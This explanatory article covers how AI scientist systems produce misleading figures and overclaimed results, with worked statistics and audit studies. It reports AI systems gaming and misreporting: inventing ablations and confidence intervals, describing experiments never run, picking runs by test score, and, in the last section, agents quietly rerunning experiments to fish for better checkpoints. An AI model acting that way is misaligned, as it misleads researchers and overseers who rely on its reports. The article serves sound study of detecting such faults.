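# Misleading figures and overclaimed conclusions in machine-generated research papers

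## How AI systems write research papers, and what overclaiming means

An AI scientist system is software, built on large language models, that carries out research and writes the paper with little or no human help. Most of these systems work in machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. A person supplies a topic, and hours later the system returns a manuscript laid out like a conference paper, with an abstract, figures, tables and references.

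Machine-generated papers often present results as stronger than they are. A *claim* is a statement in a paper that its results could support or contradict, and an *overclaim* is a claim larger, more general or more certain than the paper's own evidence supports. Human authors overclaim too, but a machine-generated paper describes its results after a series of automatic steps that perhaps nobody watched, and any of those steps can introduce a mismatch between the description and the result.

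### From the AI Scientist to general coding agents

The best-known system is the AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers in Britain and Canada. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version, which started from a template, a small working program written by a person, such as one that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare. The system proposed changes to the template, tested them, wrote a paper about each and reviewed the paper, for less than $15 per paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the template and replaced the fixed sequence of experiments with a search over many variants. One of the three papers the team submitted to a workshop passed its peer review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described both versions in the journal Nature. Co-author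 Jeff Clune estimated in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that the accepted paper took up to 15 hours and about $140 to produce.

Coding agents can now write research papers without a purpose-built pipeline. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a general-purpose product in which a language model reads and writes files and runs commands until it has finished a task. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three such agents a field of computer science and a short guideline for each stage, and got 117 complete papers at about $9 each. FARS, the purpose-built system they used for comparison, reportedly cost over $1,000 a paper. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let the agent choose the question too. He used an instruction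 document and two reusable procedures instead of pipeline code, and all five runs he reports produced a revised paper, with the computing done on one laptop. Agents have also written papers outside machine learning. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), they wrote follow-ups to recent work in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry.

### Where a statement can come loose from its result

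The AI Scientist remains the best example for following the steps an AI system takes to write a paper, because its developers published the code, the prompts and a frank list of faults.

The system first generates a batch of ideas. In the template version, the language model writes a hypothesis and an experimental plan for each idea, and rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops ideas too similar to existing work. The prompt describes the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". In the later version, the model writes each proposal like an abstract, including the outcome it expects. It may therefore write that a method improves something before any experiment has run. If the results are disappointing and no later step rewrites that claim, the paper reports the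 expected improvement rather than what the experiments found.

Next the system turns the plan into a program, and the paper's description of the method may not match the code. Lu and colleagues examined one machine-generated paper from 2024 about a network with two branches, one for the overall structure of the data and one for local detail. The local branch was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input. The code enlarged the input but then used only its first two dimensions, so the branch received an input of the original size. The experiments were run and the main results did improve, but the paper attributed the improvement to a method the code did not implement. Other ideas from the same system gave a language model access to the text it was supposed to predict, which makes a high score meaningless.

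The two versions differ most in how they run experiments. The template version plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. It makes up to four attempts to repair code that crashes, and after each experiment it writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. Yamada's version builds a tree in which each node is one program together with its results and plots. The system picks nodes to repair or refine, guided by a language model's assessment of their scores, training curves and plot quality. The work has four stages: getting a program working, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time to see which ones matter). After each stage, a language model chooses the most promising node, and the next stage starts from it.

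A search of this kind tries many options and keeps those that score well, some of which do so by luck. Yamada and colleagues partly addressed this by having the system repeat the chosen experiment at the end of each stage with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix a run's randomness, and report the average and the spread. This corrects for a lucky seed if the paper reports only the repeats. But the repeats all use the same test data, the portion researchers hold back to measure the finished method, so they can't correct for a choice made by looking at that data. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found this problem in the second AI Scientist and in another system, Agent Laboratory. The step that chose which experiments to report had access to test scores and favoured runs that did well on them, even where other measures were weak. Both systems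 also sometimes used only part of a dataset, or made up a new one, without saying so in the paper.

Comparison can fail even when selection does not. The first AI Scientist sometimes changed the metric, the quantity that measures success, and then compared the new method's score with a baseline score on the old metric. (A *baseline* is the existing method against which a new one is compared.)

The 2024 system could not view its own plots. Its coding assistant wrote a plotting script and a note on what each plot contained, and the system drew on that note when writing the paper. The second version passes each plot to a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. The model looks for missing legends, unclear labels and misleading displays, and later for captions that do not fit their figures. This is an improvement, but the model does not check plots against the files used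 to make them, so a clean, well-labelled plot of the wrong run could pass. It also misses some errors it is meant to catch. For example, a caption in the paper that the workshop reviewers accepted misdescribed the plot of validation loss.

The template version writes the text by filling in an empty conference template section by section, introduction first, from the notes and figures. Its prompt includes an instruction to use only real results, but the model can still invent content to fill a section. An early version of the prompt also required confidence intervals and ablation studies in every paper. When there was no computing budget for ablations, the model sometimes invented an entire table of them. Lu and colleagues fixed this by instructing the model to include only results it had directly observed, though it still made up smaller facts, such as the type of processor used.

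In the last step, an automated reviewer (a language model) reads the paper and gives it comments and a score. In the version that Lu and colleagues describe in Nature, a model reads the PDF five times independently and then merges the five reviews into a decision. It reads the manuscript, where an invented number looks the same as a measured one, but not the *run records*, which are the code, logs and result files from the experiments. In Fujimura's setup, a reviewer from another model family gets the records as well as the draft, re-runs the study from them, and sends its findings back to the agent, which has two hours to revise.

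Finally, revision can introduce mismatches between a paper's text and its results. *Beyond the Text* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of keeping such papers consistent to systems often generating and refining the document, code and experiments independently. If someone re-runs an experiment after fixing a bug, the abstract may keep the old number. Polishing may also turn "slightly higher in two settings" into "higher".

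### Five runs of an invented method

In this invented example, an AI scientist system has devised a new way to train an image classifier. The system trains the classifier five times with the new method and five times with the baseline. After each run, it records the classifier's accuracy, which is the percentage of test images it labels correctly.

| Run | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
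| Seed 2 | 73.9 | 72.1 |
| Seed 3 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| Seed 4 | 72.4 | 71.9 |
| Seed 5 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Mean | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.56 | 0.52 |

Five runs of one method can give five different scores because training a neural network involves chance. The network starts from random values and trains on examples in a random order. The seed fixes these random choices, so a run with the same seed and setup should give the same score, or very nearly. A new seed gives a somewhat different score even though the method has not changed.

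The *mean* is the sum of the five scores divided by five. The *standard deviation* measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean. To calculate it, we square each score's distance from the mean, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of runs, and take the square root. For the new method, the squares add up to 9.78. Dividing by four gives 2.445, and the square root of that is 1.56. For the baseline, the squares add up to 1.10, which gives a standard deviation of 0.52.

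These data show no improvement. The new method's mean is 0.1 of a point higher, but its scores vary by a point or two from seed to seed. Welch's 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 1.8 points in the baseline's favour to 2.0 points in the new method's. With other seeds, the baseline could easily have had the higher mean. The data also do not establish that the methods are equally good, since five runs are too few to rule out a modest gain or loss. An honest paper could report at most that it found no difference, and perhaps that the new method's scores seemed to vary more.

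### Overclaim, spin, selective reporting, fabrication, misattribution

"Our method improves accuracy" would be an overclaim on these data, although 71.6 is larger than 71.5. "Our method does not affect accuracy" would also be an overclaim, because it is too certain in the other direction. Claims can also be too general. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a paper in which an agent looked for useful signals inside a type of neural network. After the few it tried failed, the agent concluded that no such signals existed. Viet Nguyen, whose unpublished research supplied the question, reviewed the result and called this conclusion a "huge leap".

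*Spin* is wording or emphasis that makes a null or negative result read as a success. In the invented case, an example might be "The new method matches a strong baseline and reaches peaks of 73.9%." The first AI Scientist produced a cruder example in its two-branch paper, which measured the distance between generated data and real data, where lower is better. The paper listed an increase in that distance as "Moons: 3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)".

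*Selective reporting* means showing only some of the runs, baselines, metrics or datasets that were tried, without saying so. If a paper drops seeds 3 and 5 from the new method's results without disclosing it, the method's mean rises to 72.5, one point above the baseline. *Post-hoc selection* means choosing what to report after seeing which results look best. The two usually occur together, but a paper that openly reports "the best three of five runs" has selected post hoc without reporting selectively, and its readers can take the selection into account.

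The remaining two terms concern where a number came from. *Fabrication* is reporting a result that was never produced or an experiment that was never run, such as a sixth run at 74.8 or the table of ablations that nobody had run. *Misattribution* is reporting a real number as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. If the paper gave the new method's result as 71.6 with a standard deviation of 0.52, both numbers would be real, but 0.52 is the baseline's standard deviation, so the new method would look three times steadier than it was.

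*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) shows that searching an agent's files for a number does not settle whether a reported result is genuine. In one agent's paper, a sentence gave 0.1000 as the result for a particular model. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple check would have passed it. But the closest match was a configuration setting, and human annotators judged that the number did not belong to the result in the sentence. A number that appears nowhere in the files may still be genuine, because the agent may have computed it and never saved it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore label such numbers "not found" rather than "fabricated".

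Other researchers define fabrication differently. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) counts as fabrication any discrepancy between the described method and the code, or between the reported results and those the code produces when run. Zhang and colleagues use "fabricated results" to mean numbers that do not match the underlying outputs. Under both definitions, 71.6 with a standard deviation of 0.52 is fabricated, although under a narrower definition it is misattributed.

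### True numbers, false impression

Fabrication and misattribution are faults in where a number comes from, while overclaiming and spin are faults in how the number is presented. A paper with no fabricated or misattributed numbers can still be full of overclaiming and spin. For example, the sentence "The new method reaches 73.9%, while the baseline averages 71.5%" reports two correct numbers from the invented data, both of which are in the logs. But it compares the new method's best run with the baseline's average run, so a reader will believe the gain is 2.4 points. The gap is 1.8 points between the two best runs and 0.1 between the two means.

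Checks on individual numbers cannot catch this. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes several useful ones, including the share of a paper's numerical claims that match an entry in the experiment log. The misleading sentence would score perfectly on that check because each of its numbers is in the log. It misleads by pairing those numbers and leaving out the three runs below 72. The same thing happened in Fujimura's runs, where the reviewer recomputed all five first drafts from their records but still found problems in how the agent had interpreted the results.

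Accurate numbers can also make the statements around them seem more credible. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a September 2026 session in which Anthropic's Fable 5 model was helping to prepare the paper. The model gave correct tables from the result files alongside three unsupported statements about the paper. "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine," it wrote afterwards. The problem wasn't visible in the responses, so a person had to check them, and anyone who had spot-checked only the tables would have been reassured. This is a single case and can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

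None of these definitions includes intent, for two reasons. First, a reader can compare the paper with the run records, if they are available, but it is much harder to find out why the system wrote a sentence. The sentence is equally misleading whatever the reason. Second, the steps described above can produce overclaims without any aim to deceive, such as when a prompt requires a table, a search keeps the run that scored best by luck, or a model writes about a figure it cannot see. Even the "3.3% improvement" may have an innocent explanation, since Lu and colleagues report that their system had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger.

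Intent still matters for other questions, such as whether to trust the same model with other work, and sometimes there is evidence about it. In Owen's InnovationEval, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise, agents submitted the best of many near-identical runs and disclosed this in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they were aware of the practice. That awareness makes the conduct worse, but the claim in the paper would have been too strong for its evidence even without it.

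## Checking whether a figure shows what the data say

A result usually reaches a figure in three steps. An experiment saves numbers to a file, a plotting script reads a file and draws the plot, and a language model writes the caption and the sentences that refer to it. A plot can look professional despite a mistake at any step. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, treats this as the central difficulty with machine-made tables and figures. Its examples include wrong labels and invalid numerical relationships.

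Some of the checks below need only the paper, while the rest need the run records, especially the plotting script and the files it reads.

### Axis labels and units

An axis label is text that the model writes in the plotting script, and nothing links it to the plotted numbers. Suppose a script plots accuracy on the test data, and the model later edits it to plot accuracy on the validation data, which is used to choose settings. If the model doesn't update the label, the script still runs without an error, and the axis is still labeled "Test accuracy".

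Unclear units can make a figure misleading even when every number is right. In the invented example, the new method's best run (73.9%) beats the baseline's mean (71.5%) by 2.4 percentage points. That is also a 3.4% increase in accuracy relative to the baseline and an 8.4% cut in errors, because the error rate falls from 28.5% to 26.1%. An axis labelled "Improvement (%)" could show any of the three. A reader can find out which by recalculating one bar from the paper's table. A reader who has the script can also compare the label with the name of the column it plots.

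### Where the axis starts

Suppose the system draws the best run (73.9) and the baseline mean (71.5) as two bars on an axis that starts at 71. The bars are then 2.9 and 0.5 units tall, so the best run's bar is 5.8 times as tall as the baseline's, although its score is only 1.03 times as high.

The statistician Edward Tufte proposed a measure for this kind of distortion in his 1983 book *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*. His *lie factor* is the size of the effect in the graphic divided by the size of the effect in the data. The size of an effect here means the change from one value to another, divided by the starting value:

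- in the graphic, (2.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 4.8, an increase of 480%
- in the data, (73.9 − 71.5) / 71.5 = 0.0336, an increase of 3.4%
- the lie factor is 4.8 / 0.0336, or about 143.

An accurate graphic has a lie factor of 1, and Tufte regarded anything above 1.05 or below 0.95 as substantial distortion.

For two bars on a shortened axis, the gain appears in both effects and cancels out, so the lie factor is the baseline's score divided by its distance from the start of the axis, here 71.5 / 0.5. It therefore depends on where the axis starts and not on how good the new method is.

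| Axis starts at | Height of best run | Height of baseline mean | Ratio of heights | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.9 | 71.5 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 50 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 1.11 | 3.3 |
| 70 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 48 |
| 71 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 143 |

Matplotlib, the standard plotting library for Python, starts ordinary bar charts at zero unless the script overrides it. A shortened axis on a bar chart therefore usually comes from a line that the model wrote, which a reader with the script can find by searching for the command, usually "ylim" or "set_ylim". The line may be there only to make the plot clearer, since bars of 73.9 and 71.5 look almost identical on an axis that starts at zero.

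Unlike bar charts, line and dot plots can reasonably start above zero, because the reader judges a mark's position and not its length. Matplotlib normally fits their axes to the data, but a badly chosen axis range can crop out some of the points. If the system plotted all ten runs of the invented example as dots, an axis from 71 to 74 would leave out the baseline's 70.8 and the new method's two worst runs, 70.1 and 70.4. An axis from 70 to 74 would include every run and still show the small differences.

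### What a bar or point stands for

The two-bar chart also compares a best run with a mean, and starting the axis at zero would not fix that. A caption should state whether each bar or point is a single run, the mean of several, or the best of several, and give the number of runs. If it doesn't, the table may help. For example, a bar at 73.9 can't be the same quantity as a table entry of 71.6.

Automated systems make this mistake easily because they leave behind so many result files. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Tokyo system that starts from one published paper and its code, modifies the method until a version beats the original, runs ablations and writes a paper. Every experiment saves its scores in the same format, and one fixed script draws the plots. The coding agent has instructions not to change that script, which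 makes it harder for the agent to adjust an axis in its own favour. But the script plots whatever file it receives, so if the agent's commands pointed it to results from an earlier version of the method, it would produce a normal-looking plot of the wrong experiment.

Yamada and colleagues describe a separate step in the second AI Scientist that plots the mean and standard deviation of repeats with different seeds, which offers some protection. The search also produces plots from single runs, so figures still need checking. The most reliable check is to open the file the script reads, count the runs in it and recompute one bar. The next section covers whether the system picked a run because it scored well.

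### Error bars

An error bar is a line through a point or the top of a bar that shows how uncertain or variable the value is. Authors use the same symbol for several quantities, so it means little without a definition. The five runs of each method in the invented example give all of these:

| Quantity | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | ±1.56 | ±0.52 |
| Standard error of the mean | ±0.70 | ±0.23 |
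| 95% confidence interval for the mean | ±1.94 | ±0.65 |
| Lowest to highest run | 70.1 to 73.9 | 70.8 to 72.1 |

The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, while the standard error describes how much the mean would vary if all five runs were repeated. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With five runs, the 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on each side of the mean. If a paper draws standard errors without saying so, the new method will look more than twice as steady as it would with standard deviations.

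Standard deviations can also differ because of software defaults. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, divides by the number of runs, while pandas, a common library for tables, divides by one less. From the same five scores, NumPy gives 1.40 and pandas gives 1.56. If a model uses one library for the table and the other for the plot, the paper will show two different standard deviations for the same scores.

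A script may also compute an error bar for the wrong source of variation. If the test set had 10,000 images, a single run at 71.6% would have a standard error of about 0.45 points, which reflects the chance of having drawn easier or harder images. That error bar is valid, but it doesn't measure how results vary between seeds, so it can't show that a method reliably beats its baseline.

The worst case is an invented confidence interval. One of the papers from Miyai's system proposes a new way to recognise images of a kind absent from the training data. Its appendix reports averages over three seeds, statistically significant gains and 95% confidence intervals, including one of 2.7 to 3.1 points for the gain on a dataset of wildlife photographs. Miyai and colleagues note in the margin that the experiment ran only once. A standard deviation cannot be calculated from one run, because the formula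 would divide by zero. An AI reviewer had criticised a paper on the same method, from an earlier version of the system, for having no error bars and only one seed. The later paper added confidence intervals but still used only one seed. Nobody has shown that the criticism led the system to invent them, but a writing model can add error bars more easily than it can run more experiments.

### Caption and text against the plot

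A good way to check a caption is to cover it, describe the plot in one's own words, and then compare the two. Every sentence in the text that cites a figure needs a similar check of whether someone who saw only the plot would reach the same conclusion.

A writing model may fail this test because it has never examined the plot. In Miyai's system, the drafting prompt gives the writing agent a list of plot files and a description of each, which another model wrote after looking at the images. A later step checks the draft for inconsistencies using the same descriptions, so an error in one of them can enter the paper and go undetected.

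That later prompt also contains conflicting instructions. The model is supposed to report biased interpretations of plots, and an example in the prompt's template flags an overstated claim. But the instruction for section-by-section advice is "Instead of flagging claims as overstated, suggest how to rephrase or restructure the narrative", with the aim of making the claims more compelling on the existing evidence.

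Miyai and colleagues released three papers generated by their system, with their own comments in the margins. A team member who knew the original work well had picked each paper as the best of six, so the three represent the system's better output. The developers compared the text with the code and results, and found claims in two of the papers that the figures do not support.

One of those papers, on detecting whether a language model saw a given text during training, describes "dramatic distributional changes" in a pair of histograms. The underlying measure, AUROC, which runs from 50% for guessing to 100% for perfect separation, rose from 68.4% to 70.0%. According to the margin note, the difference is not dramatic and is hard to see from the figure alone. The paper also claims to beat the baseline at every value of one setting. The figure it relies on shows how that setting affects the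 new method, but the system had no matching results for the baseline, so the comparison is unsupported.

The image-recognition paper has the same fault in a more obvious form. Its text reports much better separation than the baseline, but the figure beside it shows only the new method. Four figures in the appendix are described as comparisons in their captions or the text but show only one side. One caption describes a comparison of learnable and frozen versions of a component, then adds "learnable version shown" in brackets. A reader can catch this without run records by looking in the plot for each thing the caption compares.

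The developers also found that some papers described experiments that never took place, although the writing agent's instructions prohibited including nonexistent results. The image-recognition paper mentions trying a second scoring method, which the system never did, and a paper extending that second method describes auxiliary experiments that never ran. Miyai and colleagues warn that such inventions tend to appear in the ablations and analysis rather than the main results, and that even a careful human reviewer may miss them there.

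The problem was worse during development. When an AI reviewer commented that a draft had too few ablations, the writing agent often invented some in the next revision, and the review score went up. The team then added a prohibition that included the line "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS." They also gave the agent structured summaries of what each experiment had done and found. The summaries mattered more than the prohibition, because without enough correct information about the experiments, the agent still tended to invent results.

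The paper misdescribes one of the ablations that did run. It reports a drop from 93.0% to 92.1% after removing a schedule that changes the training objective over time, but the system had reversed the schedule instead of removing it.

The evidence comes from three papers by one system, mostly running on a 2025 model, and the system's developers did the checking. It can't be used to estimate how often machine-written papers in general contain misleading figures or overclaimed conclusions. The developers also found no invented references in the three papers and no methods that exploited the test data. The report is valuable because the annotators had the code and result files and had written two of the three original papers, so they could tell a weak claim from a false one.

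The second AI Scientist's paper that passed workshop review had a similar fault. Besides the caption that misdescribed validation loss, Yamada and colleagues found a plot that contradicted the text by showing one type of network clearly outperforming another.

### Duplicated and missing figures

Scientific American lists duplicated figures among the faults in the AI Scientist's papers. Duplicates arise easily when one script draws a plot for each run and another combines the runs. The instructions for Miyai's system warn of a case in which one figure shows average training accuracy with a shaded band and another shows the same three runs as separate lines. Both plots may be correct, but if a paper presents them as two pieces of evidence, a reader will count the same runs twice. Comparing the plotted values, or the data files behind them, will catch duplicates that differ only in colour or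 layout.

A plot that the system drew and then left out of the paper is harder to notice than a citation to a figure that doesn't exist. Miyai's system uses an image-reading model to pick out figures that add little to the paper, then removes them or moves them to the appendix. This makes the paper tidier, but the model might well treat a flat curve that shows no improvement as uninformative. A reader with the run records can list every plot the system produced and ask why some were left out.

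### What an image-reading critic can know

During experiments, the second AI Scientist uses an image-reading critic to check each plot for clarity and misleading display. If the critic finds a problem, the system marks the whole experiment as faulty, just as if the code had crashed, and may try to repair it. During writing, the critic receives a screenshot of each figure, its caption and the passages that refer to it. It checks whether the figure matches its caption and whether the appendix repeats a figure from the main text.

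The system finds those passages by searching for "Figure 1", "Figure 2" and so on. A sentence in the abstract that draws on a figure without naming it would therefore not reach the critic.

Without the result files, it can't check whether a bar labelled "mean of five runs" is really the best run, whether an error bar came from three seeds or from none, or which runs the system left out. In the accepted workshop paper, about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, so some of the apparent learning might have been memorization. No plot could have revealed this overlap, which Yamada and colleagues found by examining the code.

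Some audits of figures check even less. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that found no substantive mismatch, within its checks, in one machine-written report. For figures, the audit checked only whether each one was in an appropriate section, so a bar chart could pass even if every bar were the wrong height.

### Tests of how well models spot bad figures

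*MisVisFix* (2025), which presents a tool for finding and correcting misleading charts, cites a catalogue of 74 ways a chart can mislead. It also cites an early test in which the language model GPT-4, when given suitable guidance, found misleading elements with moderate accuracy.

Guidance matters a great deal when models check figures against text. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could find a contradiction between a figure and the text in a complete paper. The test used 31 manuscripts, each with an error that a peer reviewer had already documented. In one, the caption of a diagram lists text as the input to the third of three setups, but the diagram shows a photograph as the input. The models received the whole PDF and a neutral request for a review.

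Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the faulty figure, but only 3.3% identified what was wrong with it. The models mentioned a nearby sound figure almost as often as the faulty one. Fluent discussion of a figure is therefore poor evidence that the model compared the figure with the text.

In a second run, the team changed one part of the request at a time, with 186 reviews for each version:

| What the model received | Reviews that identified the contradiction |
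|---|---|
| The paper and a neutral request | 4.3% |
| The same, plus an instruction to look for contradictions | 7.0% |
| The same neutral request, plus the name of the figure to examine | 20.4% |
| Both the instruction and the name | 17.2% |
| Three figures that the model itself had chosen as most central, plus the instruction | 4.8% |

Only naming the figure clearly helped. The general instruction made no reliable difference. Letting the model choose three figures did not help either, partly because its choices included the faulty one only 34% of the time; a figure can be central to a paper and still be accurate.

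These rates are probably too high. Other models graded the reviews, and when two team members checked 19 of the accepted reviews from the first run, both confirmed only 10 of them. The comparison between versions is more reliable than the percentages if the graders were equally lenient throughout. The best of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 45.2% with the figure named, and the weakest, GPT-5 nano, stayed at zero. Stronger models have appeared since.

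Models also needed the page images to find some contradictions. In 20 of the manuscripts, the evidence for the contradiction was only in the drawing, such as the height of a bar or the path of an arrow. Models given only the text found none of these contradictions in 120 reviews. When given the page images and the name of the figure, they found 15.8%.

A checker that asks about each figure separately may produce a long list of concerns, most of them irrelevant. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues did not test this approach across all the figures in a paper, but when their request named a figure, 82.3% of reviews raised some concern about it, though only about a fifth identified the documented error.

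### How accurately models write plots

Better critics would matter less if models drew accurate plots. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 1,482 tasks based on scientific papers, company filings and market reports. Each task required a model to extract the right numbers from the source, calculate the quantities to plot, such as averages or ratios, and draw the chart. The team scored the numbers with F1, which is 1 for a perfect answer and falls when a model misses values it needed or supplies wrong ones.

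On the scientific papers, eight models averaged 0.69 for extracting the numbers but 0.24 for the calculated values, where none scored above 0.29. When the input included the paper's full text as well as its data, the averages fell to 0.60 and 0.21. The models make these errors before they draw the chart, so a chart can follow every instruction about its type, labels and colours and still plot the wrong values.

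The drawing step caused errors too. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues gave the models data already extracted and calculated, and asked only for a chart. Using Python, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash produced a working chart 73.5% of the time on average, and their charts passed about half of a list of yes-or-no checks on instructions, data and presentation. Both models did better when they wrote the chart as a web page, with an average of 95.7% for working charts and 57% for checks passed. Yet when eight models could choose freely, they picked Python in 1,591 of 1,600 trials.

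A model that can reproduce a finished chart well may still plot the wrong values when it has to derive them. *RealChart2Code* (2026) compared 14 models on writing code for charts based on real data. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest overall score, 8.2, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.0 on the basic task of replicating a chart.

An AI scientist system has some advantages over the models in Tang's test, since it reads result files from its own code instead of long documents and can repair a script that crashes. The tested models also date from 2025, and their F1 scores are based on matching values, without checking that each value has the right label. The scores therefore can't predict how many plots in a machine-written paper will be wrong. They are still a reason to check the calculation between the result file and the plot, which a reader can do by recomputing a single bar.

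### How common figure faults are

No published audit of machine-written papers counts figure faults separately. *Beyond the Text* found at least one inconsistency in 28 of 96 sets of machine-written research files, but the most common types were code that did not match the described method (10 cases) and leaks of test data or labels (7 cases). FabScore treats figures, like statements in the text, as claims to verify.

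Studies of published and submitted conference papers give a rough idea of how common faulty figures ordinarily are. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.66 per paper. Of these, 9.3% concerned tables or figures, or about 0.4 per paper for the two combined. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), the collection from which Zhang and Qiu's team took their 31 cases, contains 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The most common kinds were mismatches between figure and text and contradictions within a figure. The collection includes only papers with a known problem, so it can't show how often such problems occur. Neither source shows whether machine-written papers have more faulty figures than papers by people.

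## Finding out whether runs, baselines or benchmarks were chosen for their results

A figure can plot the right file with the right labels and still mislead if the system picked that result from many. The system can inflate a result through its choice of run, baseline, dataset or metric. The manuscript usually contains only the options the system chose, but the run records should also contain the ones it passed over, if the system saved them.

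### The best of several runs

Suppose the scores from single runs of a method are normally distributed around its true mean. The best of several runs will then usually lie above that mean. Any one run has about an 87% chance of scoring less than 1.13 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance that five runs all do so is 0.87⁵, or about 50%. The best of five therefore has about an even chance of scoring higher than that, and on average it lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

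The gap grows with the number of runs. The last two columns apply it to the invented example, treating its means (71.6 and 71.5) and standard deviations (1.56 and 0.52) as the true ones:

| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.5 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
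| 20 | 1.87 | 74.5 | 72.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.5 | 72.8 |

The new method's best run scored 73.9, which was, by luck, slightly above the expected 73.4. Comparing that run with the baseline's mean turns a difference of 0.1 points into one of 2.4. The larger difference also looks like overwhelming evidence to a reader who judges it by the baseline's spread, because it equals 4.6 of the baseline's standard deviations.

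Comparing the best run of each method still exaggerates the difference. The gap is then 1.8 points, because the new method's scores vary three times as much as the baseline's. Running both methods more often would favor the more variable one further. With 20 runs each, the expected gap would be about 2.0 points, although the means would still be 0.1 apart.

A reader can check whether the manuscript gives the number of seeds and a mean with a measure of spread, and whether it treats both methods the same way. Results from seeds 2, 4 and 7 with no explanation suggest that other seeds were run but not reported. If the manuscript gives a single score with no spread, a reader can't tell whether it came from the first run or the best of twenty. Such scores are common in this kind of work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of four attempts at autonomous research, lists single-seed experiments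 among the systems' failures.

Run records can show whether the reported run was chosen for its score. A reader can count the runs that share its configuration and see where its score ranks among theirs. Gaps in the run numbering may mean that the system deleted or overwrote weaker runs.

### Whether the selection step looks at test scores

Luo and colleagues found that when Agent Laboratory and the second AI Scientist use a language model to choose which experiments to report, test scores influence the choice. They tested this with a task they invented so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, labelled as accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol". The AI scientist system has to write a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

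The team collected 20 research projects from each system. From each project's logs they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and left everything else alone. A selection step that ignored test scores would have gone on choosing the same experiments. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones:

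| System and test scores | Chose the experiment ranked best on training and validation data | Chose the one ranked worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist-v2, original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| AI Scientist-v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist responded more strongly, choosing the experiment with the worst training and validation results about half the time. This result doesn't show how many points selecting on test scores adds to a typical paper's results. Validation and test scores usually agree, so selecting on either will often pick the same experiment. The inflation will be largest when a system chooses among many nearly equal experiments, because luck then determines which has the highest test score.

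A reader of the manuscript can't see any of this. The evidence is in the selection prompts and the logs, which show whether test scores were among the material the model judged. (A system can also select whole drafts by an automated reviewer's score, which is a separate problem.)

### Near-identical runs in InnovationEval

Those two systems include a selection step by design, but an agent that controls its own experiments can also create an opportunity to select. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how this happened in InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a better method of post-training, the further training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. Each had 3,000 hours of time on a GPU (the type of chip that trains AI models), a strong existing method to beat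 and no internet access.

Epoch compared the two models' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

When the agents struggled to make progress, they did near-identical reruns. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. One run can produce several, so there may be many more checkpoints to choose from than runs.

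Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups described their new mechanisms in detail, although those mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

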